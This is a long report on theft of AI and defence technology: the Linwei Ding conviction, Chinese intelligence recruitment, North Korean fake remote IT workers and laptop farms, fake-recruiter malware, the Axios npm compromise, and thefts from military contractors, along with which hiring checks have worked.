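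In late 2023 Ding also applied to a Shanghai talent plan, a government scheme that rewards experts for bringing their skills to China. He wrote that he would "help China to have computing power infrastructure" of international standard. The Justice Department said he also meant to help two state-controlled organisations with a supercomputer and custom AI chips.

### What the jury found and the judge threw out

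Prosecutors charged Ding with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each category of secrets. His lawyers argued that the documents weren't trade secrets and that the government was turning Google's staff rules into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). After an 11-day trial and three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

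To convict Ding on the espionage counts, the jury had to find that he intended or knew that his theft would benefit the Chinese government or a body it controlled. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled before the trial that the Chinese government need not have sponsored the theft or received the files, Courthouse News reported, and the U.S. Court of Appeals took the same view of sponsorship in another case. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* is therefore misleading when it says that prosecutors failed to prove Ding was working for China. They failed to prove the required intent or knowledge, which is easier to prove than working for China.

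The government's evidence that Ding wanted to work with state bodies came mostly from September 2023 onwards, but he had finished the main copying that April. Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer Ding's intentions in April from what he did in the autumn. Prosecutors replied that Ding could have had the plan since May 2022, and that the December download was part of the same crime. Chhabria answered that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

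On 20 August 2026, Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and let the seven theft convictions stand. In the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that Ding meant to give officials the secrets. He wrote that even the later evidence merely suggested a wish "to make money off the Chinese government".

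That last finding weakens the government's account more than the timing does, because better-prepared prosecutors might have dealt with the timing. But a man who hopes to sell the Chinese state a supercomputer may still expect the state to benefit from it. The Justice Department is asking an appeals court to restore the espionage convictions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). If it wins, the jury's verdict can be reinstated without a new trial. Ding is appealing his theft convictions, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

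On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Chhabria may have avoided a full year because a theft sentence of that length can expose a non-citizen to deportation. Ding must also serve two years of supervised release and pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that he was fined $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) reports $25,000. Both amounts are tiny compared with the cost of developing the technology.

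In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus under a law against foreigners who steal American trade secrets or benefit from the theft. It did not have to prove its case in court first. China's commerce ministry objected, saying the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets. Nobody has publicly shown that Zhisuan built a supercomputer from Google's documents, or that a Chinese agency obtained them.

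### Other insiders, and where their files were going

Two other well-known cases are sometimes listed with Ding's, but neither involves a proven link to the Chinese state. In August 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li. It accused him of copying confidential files about its Grok models after he had sold about $7 million of its stock and accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI did not accuse Li of working for China, and if its claims are right, the files were going to a competitor in San Francisco.

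That same month, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three former employees of TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, over secrets about its 2-nanometre manufacturing process. One had moved to Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip equipment, and allegedly asked former colleagues for information that would help his new employer win orders. Although the alleged beneficiary was Japanese, the prosecutors used Taiwan's national security law, which protects certain core technologies.

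Chenguang Gong's case is closer to Ding's. Gong, a dual citizen of China and the United States, transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer near Los Angeles, including technology for detecting nuclear missile launches. He had applied to Chinese talent programmes for years. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he pleaded guilty to one count of ordinary trade-secret theft and received 46 months in prison. That is about four times Ding's sentence. His plea did not establish that China got the files.

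The evidence of a link was stronger in the case of Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at General Electric. Zheng hid turbine designs in the code of a sunset photograph and emailed it to himself. In 2022 a jury convicted him of conspiring to commit economic espionage, and he was later sentenced to two years in prison. Prosecutors had evidence that he and a partner in China were developing turbine parts with Chinese companies and universities, with the Chinese government's support.

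Prosecutors don't always win a conviction, even when the defendant is state-owned. In July 2026 the Justice Department permanently dropped its economic espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned group, after 15 years, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. Prosecutors had accused Pangang of seeking DuPont's secret process for making a white pigment.

### How the services recruit

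Nobody is known to have recruited Ding. He seems to have seen an opportunity and looked for investors, much as the contractor i-Soon stole files and then looked for buyers. But court records show how the Ministry of State Security (MSS) recruits other people.

The strongest evidence concerns paid talks and consulting. In 2017 Xu Yanjun, an MSS officer in Jiangsu, arranged for a university in Nanjing to invite a GE Aviation engineer to speak. The engineer received $3,500 plus expenses. Using a false name, Xu then asked him for increasingly sensitive information, and eventually for a list of the files on his work laptop. By then the engineer was cooperating with the FBI, and Belgian police arrested Xu when he came to Belgium to meet the engineer. A jury in Cincinnati convicted Xu in 2021, partly on messages and files from his own accounts. Xu was after jet engine fan technology, but a researcher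 at an AI company could easily get a similar invitation, though most such invitations are harmless.

Chinese intelligence has also recruited people through LinkedIn, though the proven cases mainly involve people with government secrets. In 2017 a supposed recruiter used the site to contact Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer in debt. Mallory sold secrets to Chinese intelligence and was sentenced to 20 years in prison. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean, admitted in 2020 that he had used LinkedIn and a fake consulting firm to find Americans who would write reports for Chinese intelligence. In 2023 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that Chinese agents had approached about 20,000 people in Britain online. That figure is hard to check because he did not publish the cases, and he did not say how many of those people had helped.

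One student's recruitment has been proved in court. Ji Chaoqun came from China to study engineering in Chicago, and Xu's office had him buy background reports on eight people, including engineers it might want to recruit. He sent the reports to China labelled as exam questions, and a jury convicted him in 2022. He never stole any technology himself, which suggests that the services also want students to identify potential recruits.

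The evidence about Stanford is weaker. In May 2025 *The Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper, described a man who posed as a Stanford student, contacted women there who studied China-related topics, and urged one of them to visit China. The paper also claimed that Chinese officials press students to report on AI research. The story relied heavily on anonymous interviews and did not lead to a public prosecution. The account is plausible, since fear of reprisals would keep many students from giving their names, but it doesn't show that anyone took AI secrets.

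A 2019 US Senate investigation found that the best known of China's talent programmes, the Thousand Talents Plan, had recruited more than 7,000 people by 2017, and that some contracts required recruits to transfer technology or keep the arrangement secret. Ding, Gong and Zheng all applied to such programmes or joined them. This is good evidence that the programmes attract some thieves and give them a reason to bring something valuable. But applying to one is weak evidence that a particular person is a thief, because thousands of scientists have joined and courts have convicted very few of them of theft.

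Officials also warn that China may put pressure on employees through their relatives. Chinese authorities use this method against other targets. In 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted three men over a campaign to force a former Chinese official in New Jersey to return to China. The organisers had flown in his elderly father to persuade him. The method would work just as well on an engineer, but no court case has shown that China used someone's family to obtain secrets from an AI developer. An employee in that position would have strong reasons to keep quiet, so the absence of cases is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

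### Should developers screen by nationality?

Some officials and security specialists want to vet Chinese citizens more strictly or give them less access. They point to China's National Intelligence Law, which requires citizens to support intelligence work, and to the pressure that the authorities can put on relatives in China. They also cite the Justice Department's statement that about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. They argue that even a small difference in risk between groups deserves attention if one engineer can steal work that cost billions of dollars.

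Critics reply that prosecutions show whom investigators chose to look at. Their main example is the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage and other Chinese threats, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022. The department never published a full list of the initiative's cases, so reporters at *MIT Technology Review* compiled one in 2021.

| *MIT Technology Review*'s count | Number |
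|---|---|
| Cases | 77 |
| Defendants | 148 |
| Defendants convicted by then | 40 |
| Cases with a charge of trade-secret theft or economic espionage | 19 |
| Cases about "research integrity" | 23 |

The research integrity cases mostly accused academics of hiding Chinese jobs or funding, and several collapsed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022, after Energy Department officials indicated that he had not been obliged to disclose the ties at issue. An appeals court overturned the last conviction of Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, in 2024. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants on the list were of Chinese heritage. When the Justice Department ended the programme, it said that it had found no bias in the prosecutions, but that grouping them under one name had created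 a harmful impression of bias.

Supporters of screening argue, correctly, that failed cases about grant forms are weak evidence of how often people steal technology. The number of convictions was also low partly because many defendants were abroad, where the FBI could not arrest them, and others had not yet faced trial. The programme's cases included Xu's and Zheng's, and both convictions stand. But those convictions rested on evidence of what each defendant did, so they are a poor argument for suspecting people because of their nationality.

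Citizenship would also have been an unreliable filter in the known cases. It would have flagged Ding but probably missed Gong, who has an American passport, and Zheng and the Boeing engineer Dongfan Chung, who were both naturalised Americans. Screening by ancestry would catch them, but it would put very many innocent Americans under suspicion, and US law forbids employers to discriminate by national origin except in narrow circumstances. Employers already have to consider citizenship for some technology, because export rules treat showing it to a foreign employee as an export to that person's country.

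AI developers also have a practical reason to avoid driving Chinese researchers away. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 38 percent of the top researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. A 2025 study by another think tank, the Carnegie Endowment, followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one. A developer that drove such people away would lose far more know-how than Ding took, and some of them would legally take it to China.

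There is some evidence that suspicion drives people away. In a survey of about 1,300 Chinese American scientists, published in 2023, 61 percent said they had thought about leaving the United States. However, an advocacy group helped run the survey, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. Supporters of vetting can also reply that a company could hire freely and give only a few people access to its most valuable code. That answers much of the objection, as long as the company chooses those people by the work they do and applies the same checks to all of them.

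The House of Representatives voted in 2024 to recreate the China Initiative, but the Senate did not take up the bill. House Republicans tried again through a spending bill in 2025, but Congress left the instruction out of the final law in January 2026. The Justice Department can still bring such cases without the programme, as it did when it charged Ding and Gong after the programme ended.

Other parts of the US government have moved towards excluding Chinese citizens, though not consistently. In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields, but in August President Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students were welcome. In September NASA barred Chinese citizens from its facilities and networks, even those with valid US visas.

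Google's experience suggests that detecting unusual copying is a more useful place to start than checking nationality. Its records already contained a year of uploads from a work laptop to a personal account, and Google found them within days of looking. An alarm for that kind of copying would apply equally to a Chinese citizen, an American with debts and an engineer about to join a competitor. It would miss someone who photographs a screen or memorises a method, but a nationality check would not reliably catch that person either.

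## How do North Korean workers and recruiters get inside AI and technology firms?

North Koreans get into technology companies mainly by taking remote jobs under false identities, or by posing as recruiters and infecting job-seekers' computers. They also plant malicious code in free software that programmers download. The job fraud works because many companies now hire programmers they have never met in person.

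### How one team got its jobs

In June 2025 a man who claimed to live in Florida applied to be lead AI architect at Nisos, an American company that investigates job applicants and staff for its clients. Nisos suspected he was North Korean. It worked with law enforcement to string him along for several months and learned how his team operated. Nisos' *People, Process, Personas*, released in 2026, describes 22 workers who sent American companies at least 166,893 applications between December 2024 and September 2025 and received at least 76 job offers.

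The team began with real people's identities, buying personal details and ready-made accounts from brokers for $20 to $200 an item. They fraudulently obtained driving licences from state websites and altered the photographs. They also gave references for one another. An employer running a background check would therefore find a real American with a plausible work history and good references from apparent former colleagues.

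Each worker sent about 28 applications a day, using software that rewrote the résumé to match each advertisement. Nisos' *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation* says that 13 percent of applications led to an interview and 0.35 percent to an offer. The second figure seems to be the share of interviews that led to an offer, mislabelled as a share of applications, because 76 offers from 166,893 applications is about 0.05 percent, or one in 2,200. Employers rejected almost every application, but the team applied so often that it still got jobs.

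In video interviews, workers read ChatGPT's answers from a transparent window on the screen, so they still seemed to be looking at the interviewer. Sometimes an American helper sat in front of the camera while the worker supplied the technical answers. Other teams hire people just to talk. McKenzie (2026), in *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations*, describes a "caller" whom a team recruited for her spoken English. She had no technical skills, yet within days she had an interview with a client's chief executive. McKenzie, an independent researcher who talked their way into the team's online workspace, also accuses an American staffing agency of placing the team's members with start-ups that wanted AI and software engineers. No court has tested that accusation, but an AI start-up could end up with a North Korean worker this way without hiring them directly.

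Employers usually post a company laptop to each new employee. The North Korean team had these laptops sent to helpers in the United States, who kept them switched on and attached a device that let someone far away see the screen and use the keyboard and mouse. The worker then seems to the employer to be logging in from an American house. Investigators call a home or office full of such machines a laptop farm. Nisos found that the team recruited its helpers on Reddit, Discord and adult webcam sites, often choosing people who were short of money. It offered $300 for taking a drug test in someone else's name, or half the salary for posing as the employee.

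Each worker used one to four identities. Some did the jobs themselves, and others passed the work to an outsider they called a "bidder". The employer's code may then reach someone it doesn't know about, even under a false name.

The workers then have to get their salary out of the country. Eleven governments, including those of the United States, Japan and South Korea, described the usual routes in a joint warning on 31 July 2026, IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026). Workers avoid direct deposits by asking for cryptocurrency or a money transfer, or they give the employer someone else's bank account, whose owner keeps a fee and forwards the rest abroad.

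Nisos has high confidence that the team it investigated worked for North Korea, but some of its reasons are weak. It cites the team's preference for salaries over hacking, which any gang of job fraudsters would share. The team's favourite service for hiding its location is also weak evidence, because the service is popular in China generally. The team's private messages are more persuasive, because at least three members mentioned "Tarak" in them. Nisos takes this, with moderate confidence, to be Taraksan, a thinly populated area of North Korea.

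### The Wang case and the Californian contractor

Some of the people accused of taking part in this fraud live in the United States. On 30 June 2025 the Justice Department announced a Massachusetts prosecution of two New Jersey residents, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, as part of a nationwide operation that included searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms. Prosecutors said that between about 2021 and October 2024 the Wangs and their partners used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get remote workers jobs at more than 100 US companies, many of them among the country's 500 largest.

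The two Wangs and at least four other Americans kept employers' laptops in their homes. The Wangs also set up shell companies, such as Hopana Tech and Independent Lab, each with a website and bank accounts, so that the workers seemed to work for real American businesses. Employers paid into those accounts, and much of the money then went to partners overseas. In 2023 Kejia Wang travelled to Shenyang and to Dandong, on China's border with North Korea, to discuss the scheme.

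The scheme brought in more than $5 million, of which the American helpers received at least $696,000, or about 14 percent. The scheme cost employers at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other damage. In April 2026 a court sentenced Kejia Wang to nine years in prison and Zhenxing Wang to seven years and eight months, according to HR Dive. The indictment also charged six Chinese and two Taiwanese citizens, but no North Koreans.

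One of the employers was a defence contractor in California that develops AI-powered equipment and technologies. Between about 19 January and 2 April 2024, one of the Wangs' partners abroad remotely accessed the company's laptop and files without authorisation and stole technical data. Some of the data was marked as controlled under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which forbid companies to share defence-related technical information with foreigners without a licence.

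The case shows that a worker hired through this fraud can reach sensitive files at a company that builds AI into military equipment, and that ordinary employment rules for defence contractors did not prevent it. It doesn't show that North Korea obtained AI technology. The Justice Department did not say what the data described or whether it reached Pyongyang, and information marked under ITAR could be anything from software to a drawing of a bracket. The department also did not name the contractor or the person who opened the files.

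Prosecutors concentrate on the American helpers because the workers are out of reach. The Justice Department runs a joint programme with the FBI to pursue these helpers. In July 2025 Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm at her home in Arizona, was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison. Her scheme brought in more than $17 million from 309 American businesses. In November 2025 the department announced guilty pleas from five more helpers, one of whom was on active duty in the US Army when he took part.

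### How big is the scheme?

CrowdStrike reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had got into more than 320 companies in the previous 12 months, over three times as many as the year before. This figure, the most quoted, is probably much too low because CrowdStrike could count only the cases it found. A single team watched by Nisos received 76 job offers in about nine months, and the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) counted at least 1,600 workers in early 2025.

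Recorded Future, another security company, found an operation that sent up to 60 job applications a day under at least 22 invented identities (Salivio, 2026, *North Korean-linked fraud targets 1,100 remote jobs*). Most such applications fail.

| Source | Period | Count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Year to mid-2025 | Over 320 | Companies the workers got into |
| Chapman case | 2020 to 2023 | 309 | US employers in one scheme |
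| Wang case | 2021 to October 2024 | Over 100 | US employers in one scheme |
| Nisos | December 2024 to September 2025 | 76 | Job offers to one team |
| Salivio | Reported August 2026 | Over 1,100 | Companies that one operation applied to |

The $800 million figure for 2024 is the top of the MSMT's range. The Wang and Chapman schemes together brought in about $22 million over several years. If $800 million is right, prosecutors have found only a small part of the business.

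North Korean workers are using the same false identities and laptop farms to get jobs in healthcare and sales, according to The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026). Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, said in December 2025 that North Koreans were also increasingly applying for AI and machine-learning jobs, probably because of the demand.

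### How often do the workers steal?

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how often these workers steal data, but most probably only collect their salaries. Nisos found that the team it investigated focused on earning salaries and avoided cybersecurity jobs, where colleagues might have become suspicious. In the Wang case, which involved more than 100 employers, the Justice Department described one data theft in detail, though it said workers had also gained access to sensitive data and source code at other companies.

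Some workers steal from their employers, sometimes after many months on the job. The Justice Department charged four North Koreans, all still at large, who had worked together in the United Arab Emirates. A blockchain company in Atlanta hired one of them in about December 2020, and a Serbian cryptocurrency company hired another the following May. The Serbian company later hired a third on the second man's recommendation. In early 2022 the first two allegedly stole a total of about $915,000 in cryptocurrency, the first after 15 months at his company and the second after nine. An employer that had seen a year of good work from them would have had little reason to worry.

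Other North Korean hires attack their employer right away. In July 2024 KnowBe4, a company that trains office workers to spot hackers, hired a software engineer who turned out to be North Korean. His new laptop started loading malicious software as soon as he received it. KnowBe4's security team noticed and disconnected the laptop the same evening.

Extortion usually follows a quarrel or a dismissal. An advisory by American, Japanese, German and Australian agencies in September 2026 describes a worker who "extorted a company over payment and published its proprietary source code online", and another who defaced the website he had been hired to maintain. Google said in April 2025 that extortion had increased since the previous October, as law enforcement put more pressure on the scheme. If that pressure caused the increase, companies that get better at finding these workers can expect more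 threats for a while.

Workers probably copy code quietly more often than they extort companies. The FBI has warned that they often copy a company's code to their own accounts, according to WaterISAC's *North Korea IT Worker Threat Report* (2025). They may do this for leverage, or because a "bidder" needs the files to do the job.

### Recruiters who send infected tests

North Koreans also run the fraud in reverse by posing as employers. A fake recruiter contacts a programmer on social media or a freelance site, arranges an interview, and asks them to download and run a coding test that contains malicious software. Sometimes the interviewer invents a problem with the video call and offers a program to fix it.

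The four countries' September advisory concerns a group they call WaterPlum, which often posed as an AI or blockchain company and mainly targeted web designers, engineers and cryptocurrency specialists. *North Korean hackers infect thousands of devices across 100 countries* (Greig, 2026) reports that between December 2025 and July 2026 the group infected at least 30,000 devices in about 100 countries and stole funds or login details from some 7,000 cryptocurrency wallets. The group took more than $10.5 million in total, an average of about $1,500 a wallet.

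The software also collects browser passwords, screenshots and files, according to Slashdot's *North Korean Hackers Posed as Recruiters. They Infected 30,000 Devices Worldwide* (2026), which quotes the advisory and a report on it. Investigators found that this scheme overlaps with the fake-worker scheme. For example, another North Korean can use a photograph of a victim's identity card to apply for a job. One clue to the group's nationality, according to the agencies, was that its members stopped hacking on North Korean holidays and played games and watched football videos instead.

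Employers are at risk when a programmer takes the test on a work computer, which Recorded Future thinks has happened several times. It counted 3,136 internet addresses connected with likely targets of a group it calls PurpleBravo, and 20 organisations that may have been victims, some of them in AI. Munene, in *Fake Recruiters Linked to North Korea Hit 3,100 IPs*, links all the addresses to AI, cryptocurrency and finance firms, which makes the campaign against those firms look much larger than the count of 20 organisations does.

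In June 2026, Jade Sleet ran a more selective campaign, covered in Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (29 October 2026). Jade Sleet is Microsoft's name for TraderTraitor, the group behind the Bybit theft. Between 8 and 12 June, the group posed as an AI-powered blockchain intelligence company and approached people working in cybersecurity, AI, blockchain and recruitment, according to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's findings. It then did the same with two more fake companies. It backed each one with its own web domains and social media profiles, and with knowledge of the industry.

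Jade Sleet's choice of targets suggests that it wanted more than their personal savings. A recruiter's inbox contains other candidates' details, and a security or AI engineer may have access to an employer's systems. But the group's record is in cryptocurrency theft, and IntelFusions mentions no stolen AI technology. The group may have chosen an AI company as its disguise only because AI is fashionable.

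IntelFusions also reports that another group, Coral Sleet, has used a routine since April 2026 to hide malicious code in private GitHub projects. A separate operation in June, UNK_DeadDrop, sent developers fake coding tasks to steal cryptocurrency. *North Korean Hackers Use Fake Coding Tasks to Steal Crypto* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the hackers as only "likely" North Korean in its opening, despite its more definite headline.

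### Poisoned packages

A hacker who controls a popular free software package can reach many companies without contacting any of them, because programmers usually install packages automatically. WaterPlum puts malicious packages online for job-seekers to download. The group behind the March 2026 attack on Axios instead took over a package that people already trusted.

The Axios compromise began with a trick much like the fake recruiters'. The programmer who maintained Axios said the hackers had posed as the founder of a real company, sent an invitation to a convincing online workspace and arranged a video call. During the call, the maintainer installed what seemed to be a missing update, which gave the hackers access to the account they needed to publish two altered versions of Axios. Both versions brought in a hidden extra package, which ran a script during installation and tried to fetch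 more malicious software, according to Help Net Security's *North Korean hackers linked to Axios npm supply chain compromise*.

The attribution to North Korea is fairly strong. Google blamed UNC1069 because the attack used an updated version of a backdoor the group had used before, and some of the servers overlapped with the group's. *Axios npm Compromise* (McCarthy, 2026) lists both that name and Microsoft's name for the group, Sapphire Sleet. CrowdStrike blames the same group, so three companies with different customers agree. However, they can read one another's findings, and no government has published separate evidence.

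The altered versions were online for only about three hours. SecurityWeek reported that the security company Huntress found signs of infection on 135 machines, but Huntress sees only its own customers' computers, and the full number is unknown.

OpenAI's timing was unlucky, but its security settings also left it exposed. The automated process that signed its Mac apps identified one component by a label that can later point to different code, when it should have specified an exact version. It also set no minimum age for new packages. A one-day wait would have kept out the altered Axios, because the hackers' versions were gone long before then. OpenAI found no sign of stolen data and thinks its signing certificate probably stayed safe. It still hired outside investigators, checked every app that had been submitted to Apple under the certificate, and ended support for the old versions on 8 May.

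### Which hiring checks have worked?

Nisos caught its applicant by checking details that were hard for him to keep consistent. His résumé repeated the job advertisement and listed tools that had not existed when he supposedly used them. Two other résumés under the same name listed different employers and a different university. His email address was new, and his phone number probably belonged to an internet calling service. Nisos' *Exposing a Fraudulent DPRK Candidate* (2026) describes how the interviewers then asked him about a hurricane they had made up, which they said had just hit Florida. He looked at another screen and said "How can I say?" Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* reports that he described a little rain and wind.

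Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, had a similar success in 2025. It already suspected an applicant because his email address was on a list that other companies had shared. In the last interview, its staff asked him to hold up his identity card, prove where he was and recommend some restaurants in his home city, and he couldn't. Questions like these work because applicants haven't prepared answers, but they may not work for long against a candidate whose chatbot can search the web. They are also better suited to checking an applicant who is already under suspicion than to screening thousands of people.

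Ordinary background checks are much less effective. KnowBe4 ran one, checked references and held four video interviews before it hired its North Korean engineer. The check turned up a real person's record because the engineer was using a stolen identity. Microsoft recommends calling references, but this fails if the references are part of the same scheme and the employer hasn't found their phone numbers independently.

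The IC3 alert recommends in-person interviews but warns that workers increasingly send other people to interviews and even to meetings. An employer can make such substitutions harder by requiring the same person to show identification, collect the laptop and appear in person again after starting work. The alert's simpler warning signs include a bank account in another name, several accounts that share one identity document, and an applicant whose manner changes with the time of day. It also lists clumsy machine translation, but acknowledges that language models can now produce convincing messages.

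Some checks work only after the person has been hired. Amazon said in December 2025 that it had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Koreans from joining since April 2024, but one got in through a contractor. Keystrokes from the worker's laptop, which was in Arizona, took over 110 milliseconds to reach Amazon, much longer than they should have from inside the United States. The delay led Amazon's security team to discover that someone was controlling the laptop from abroad.

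These are companies' own accounts of their successes, and no one has tested the checks against each other. But the Amazon case points to a problem that better interviews won't solve, because a developer may interview its own engineers in person and still give access to people hired by a staffing agency or data-labelling company. Microsoft advises employers to scrutinise agency staff in particular. An AI developer could also refuse access to anyone whose identity it has not checked itself.

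## What has been stolen from defence programmes?

China and North Korea have taken large amounts of technical data about aircraft, ships and missiles, mostly from contractors rather than the armed forces. The Californian company that lost controlled data through a fake remote worker is one of many victims. Few of the known thefts involve AI, but some happened more than a decade ago, so there has been time to see whether the thieves' weapons improved.

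### The C-17, the F-22 and the F-35

Su Bin, a Chinese businessman with Canadian residency, ran a small company that dealt in aircraft cable harnesses. From October 2008 to 2014 he worked with two hackers in China, whom prosecutors identified as military officers, to steal data on American military aircraft. He pleaded guilty in March 2016, so he has admitted the basic facts.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin* describes how Su and the hackers divided the work. Su emailed one of the hackers the names of executives to target. Once the hacker had broken into a company, he sent Su lists of the files he could reach, and Su marked the useful ones in yellow. One list ran to 1,467 pages, and Su cut it down to 146 files and folders, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016).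 Su also translated stolen documents into Chinese and helped write reports on their value for military intelligence. The hackers could get into Boeing's network, but they needed someone who knew aircraft to tell them what to take. Hackers who broke into an AI developer's code repository would also need help choosing files, which any competent AI engineer could provide.

It is less clear how much they took. Kidwell, in *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government*, a history by the US Air Force's investigative office, says they stole more than 630,000 files on the C-17 transport plane. The Register's *Chinese hacker jailed for shipping aerospace secrets home* (2016) gives the same number as a claim and adds that the files came to 65 gigabytes. Prosecutors cited one hacker's claim of 85,000 files. The hackers had a reason to exaggerate, because in at least one report they asked for support to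 steal more. The facts Su admitted include no total.

The F-22 and F-35 fighter thefts were smaller. Investigators believed the group took 220 megabytes of F-22 data. One item was a training presentation about the launcher that ejects missiles from inside the aircraft. The hacker photographed the presentation on a screen and emailed it to Su. The group also had a flight test plan for the F-35. Prosecutors said the plan had taken skilled employees nearly 60,000 hours to produce.

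Su wanted to sell the data, even though he was working with military officers. Defense News (2016) quotes emails from the criminal complaint in which he expected "big money" for the C-17 files and complained that a Chinese company was "too stingy". The contractor i-Soon had similar trouble with its customers. Su was sentenced to 46 months in prison.

### The Navy's submarine data

In January and February 2018, hackers took 614 gigabytes of files from a contractor working for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Rhode Island. The files covered Sea Dragon, a secretive project to develop a supersonic anti-ship missile for submarines, and included information about sensors and submarines' cryptographic systems. Defense News (2018) reported that the contractor kept the files on an unclassified network although the material was sensitive.

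The public evidence for this theft is weaker than the evidence against Su. It comes mainly from unnamed officials who spoke to *The Washington Post*. According to SecurityWeek, the officials blamed a division of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) in Guangdong province. A Navy spokesman discussed the duty to report such incidents but did not name a culprit, and no public indictment sets out the evidence. The account is still believable, because the newspaper had specific details and agreed to a Navy request to withhold some of them.

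### Jet engines

The MSS officer Xu Yanjun received a 20-year sentence, upheld on appeal, for trying to steal General Electric (GE) technology for jet engine fans. The jury convicted him of attempts and conspiracies, which do not require a completed theft. The FBI, posing as the GE engineer he had approached, sent him a two-page document with the company's permission. The case is strong evidence of what the MSS wanted and how it operated, but it doesn't show that China obtained the technology.

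Xu got further with a French engine maker. In 2013 he had a recruit at the company's factory in China plant malicious software on a visiting French employee's computer to try to reach the company's network in France. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* does not say what, if anything, was taken from that network. It also describes a simpler method, in which Xu's colleagues took visiting engineers to dinner while others copied the contents of the computers in their hotel rooms.

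The department says the MSS coordinated fully with China's aviation organisations. If so, Xu was collecting for engineers who knew what information they lacked, which makes a stolen document much more likely to be useful.

### Andariel's victims

The indictment of Rim Jong Hyok, an alleged member of the hacking group Andariel, lists each victim of North Korea's best-documented thefts of American military data.

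| Victim | Time inside the network | What the hackers allegedly took |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's inspector general | Over three months | Over 17 GB of unclassified data |
| Satellite maker in California | Over a month | Not stated |
| Military equipment maker in Michigan | Seven months | Not stated |
| Randolph Air Force Base | Over two weeks | Nearly 1 GB |
| Robins Air Force Base | Over ten days | Over 1 GB, including employee information and passwords |
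| Contractor in Oregon | Over a month | Over 3 TB |
| Contractor in Massachusetts | Several months | Over 30 GB |
| One Taiwanese and two South Korean arms companies | Not stated | Part of a 250 GB collection on tanks, fighter jets, rockets and torpedoes |

The 250-gigabyte collection was probably more useful to Pyongyang than the Oregon or Massachusetts files, since it contained design information for weapons of the kinds North Korea builds. The Oregon theft was the largest, at three terabytes, but it included only "limited technical information" about maritime and uranium-processing projects, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The Massachusetts files described materials used in military aircraft and satellites, but much of that information dated from 2010 or earlier.

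Prosecutors also traced one of the ransoms that allegedly paid for Andariel's servers, from a Colorado clinic to the cloud computing account used to rent them. The evidence is fairly specific, but Rim has not stood trial.

The charges came with a warning from eight American, South Korean and British agencies, the FBI's *North Korea Cyber Group Conducts Global Espionage Campaign* (2024). The agencies found that Andariel looked for design drawings, contract specifications and bills of materials, which list a product's parts, and concluded that one of its main jobs is to meet the needs of North Korea's nuclear and defence programmes. The group usually got in through publicly known software flaws that its victims had not fixed.

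### South Korean ships, aircraft and arms

South Korean companies have probably lost more valuable material than American ones. In June 2016, South Korean police said North Korean hackers had taken about 40,000 defence-related documents from two large business groups, including drawings of an F-15 fighter's wings. In October 2017, an opposition lawmaker said hackers had taken a similar number of documents from Daewoo Shipbuilding in 2016. About 60 were classified, and they included designs for warships and submarines.

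Korea Aerospace Industries, which builds the KF-21 fighter, reported a suspected intrusion in 2021, and a lawmaker blamed North Korea. In December 2023, Seoul police said that Andariel had stolen 1.2 terabytes of data from South Korean organisations, including information about anti-aircraft lasers.

These accounts come from police or from politicians who had received official briefings, and the underlying evidence is mostly secret. South Korean officials know North Korean hackers well but also blame them often. Some of the lawmakers were also criticising their own government's security at the time. The Daewoo and police cases are better supported than the attribution of the aircraft maker's breach.

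### Drones and military AI

The clearest recent campaign against makers of autonomous weapons began in late March 2025. ESET's *North Korean Lazarus group targets the drone sector in Europe* (2025) describes attacks on several European defence companies, some of them heavily involved in drones. ESET, a Slovak security company, attributes the attacks to Lazarus, its umbrella name for North Korean hackers. Employees received fake job offers with attached malicious software that could take over their computers and steal files.

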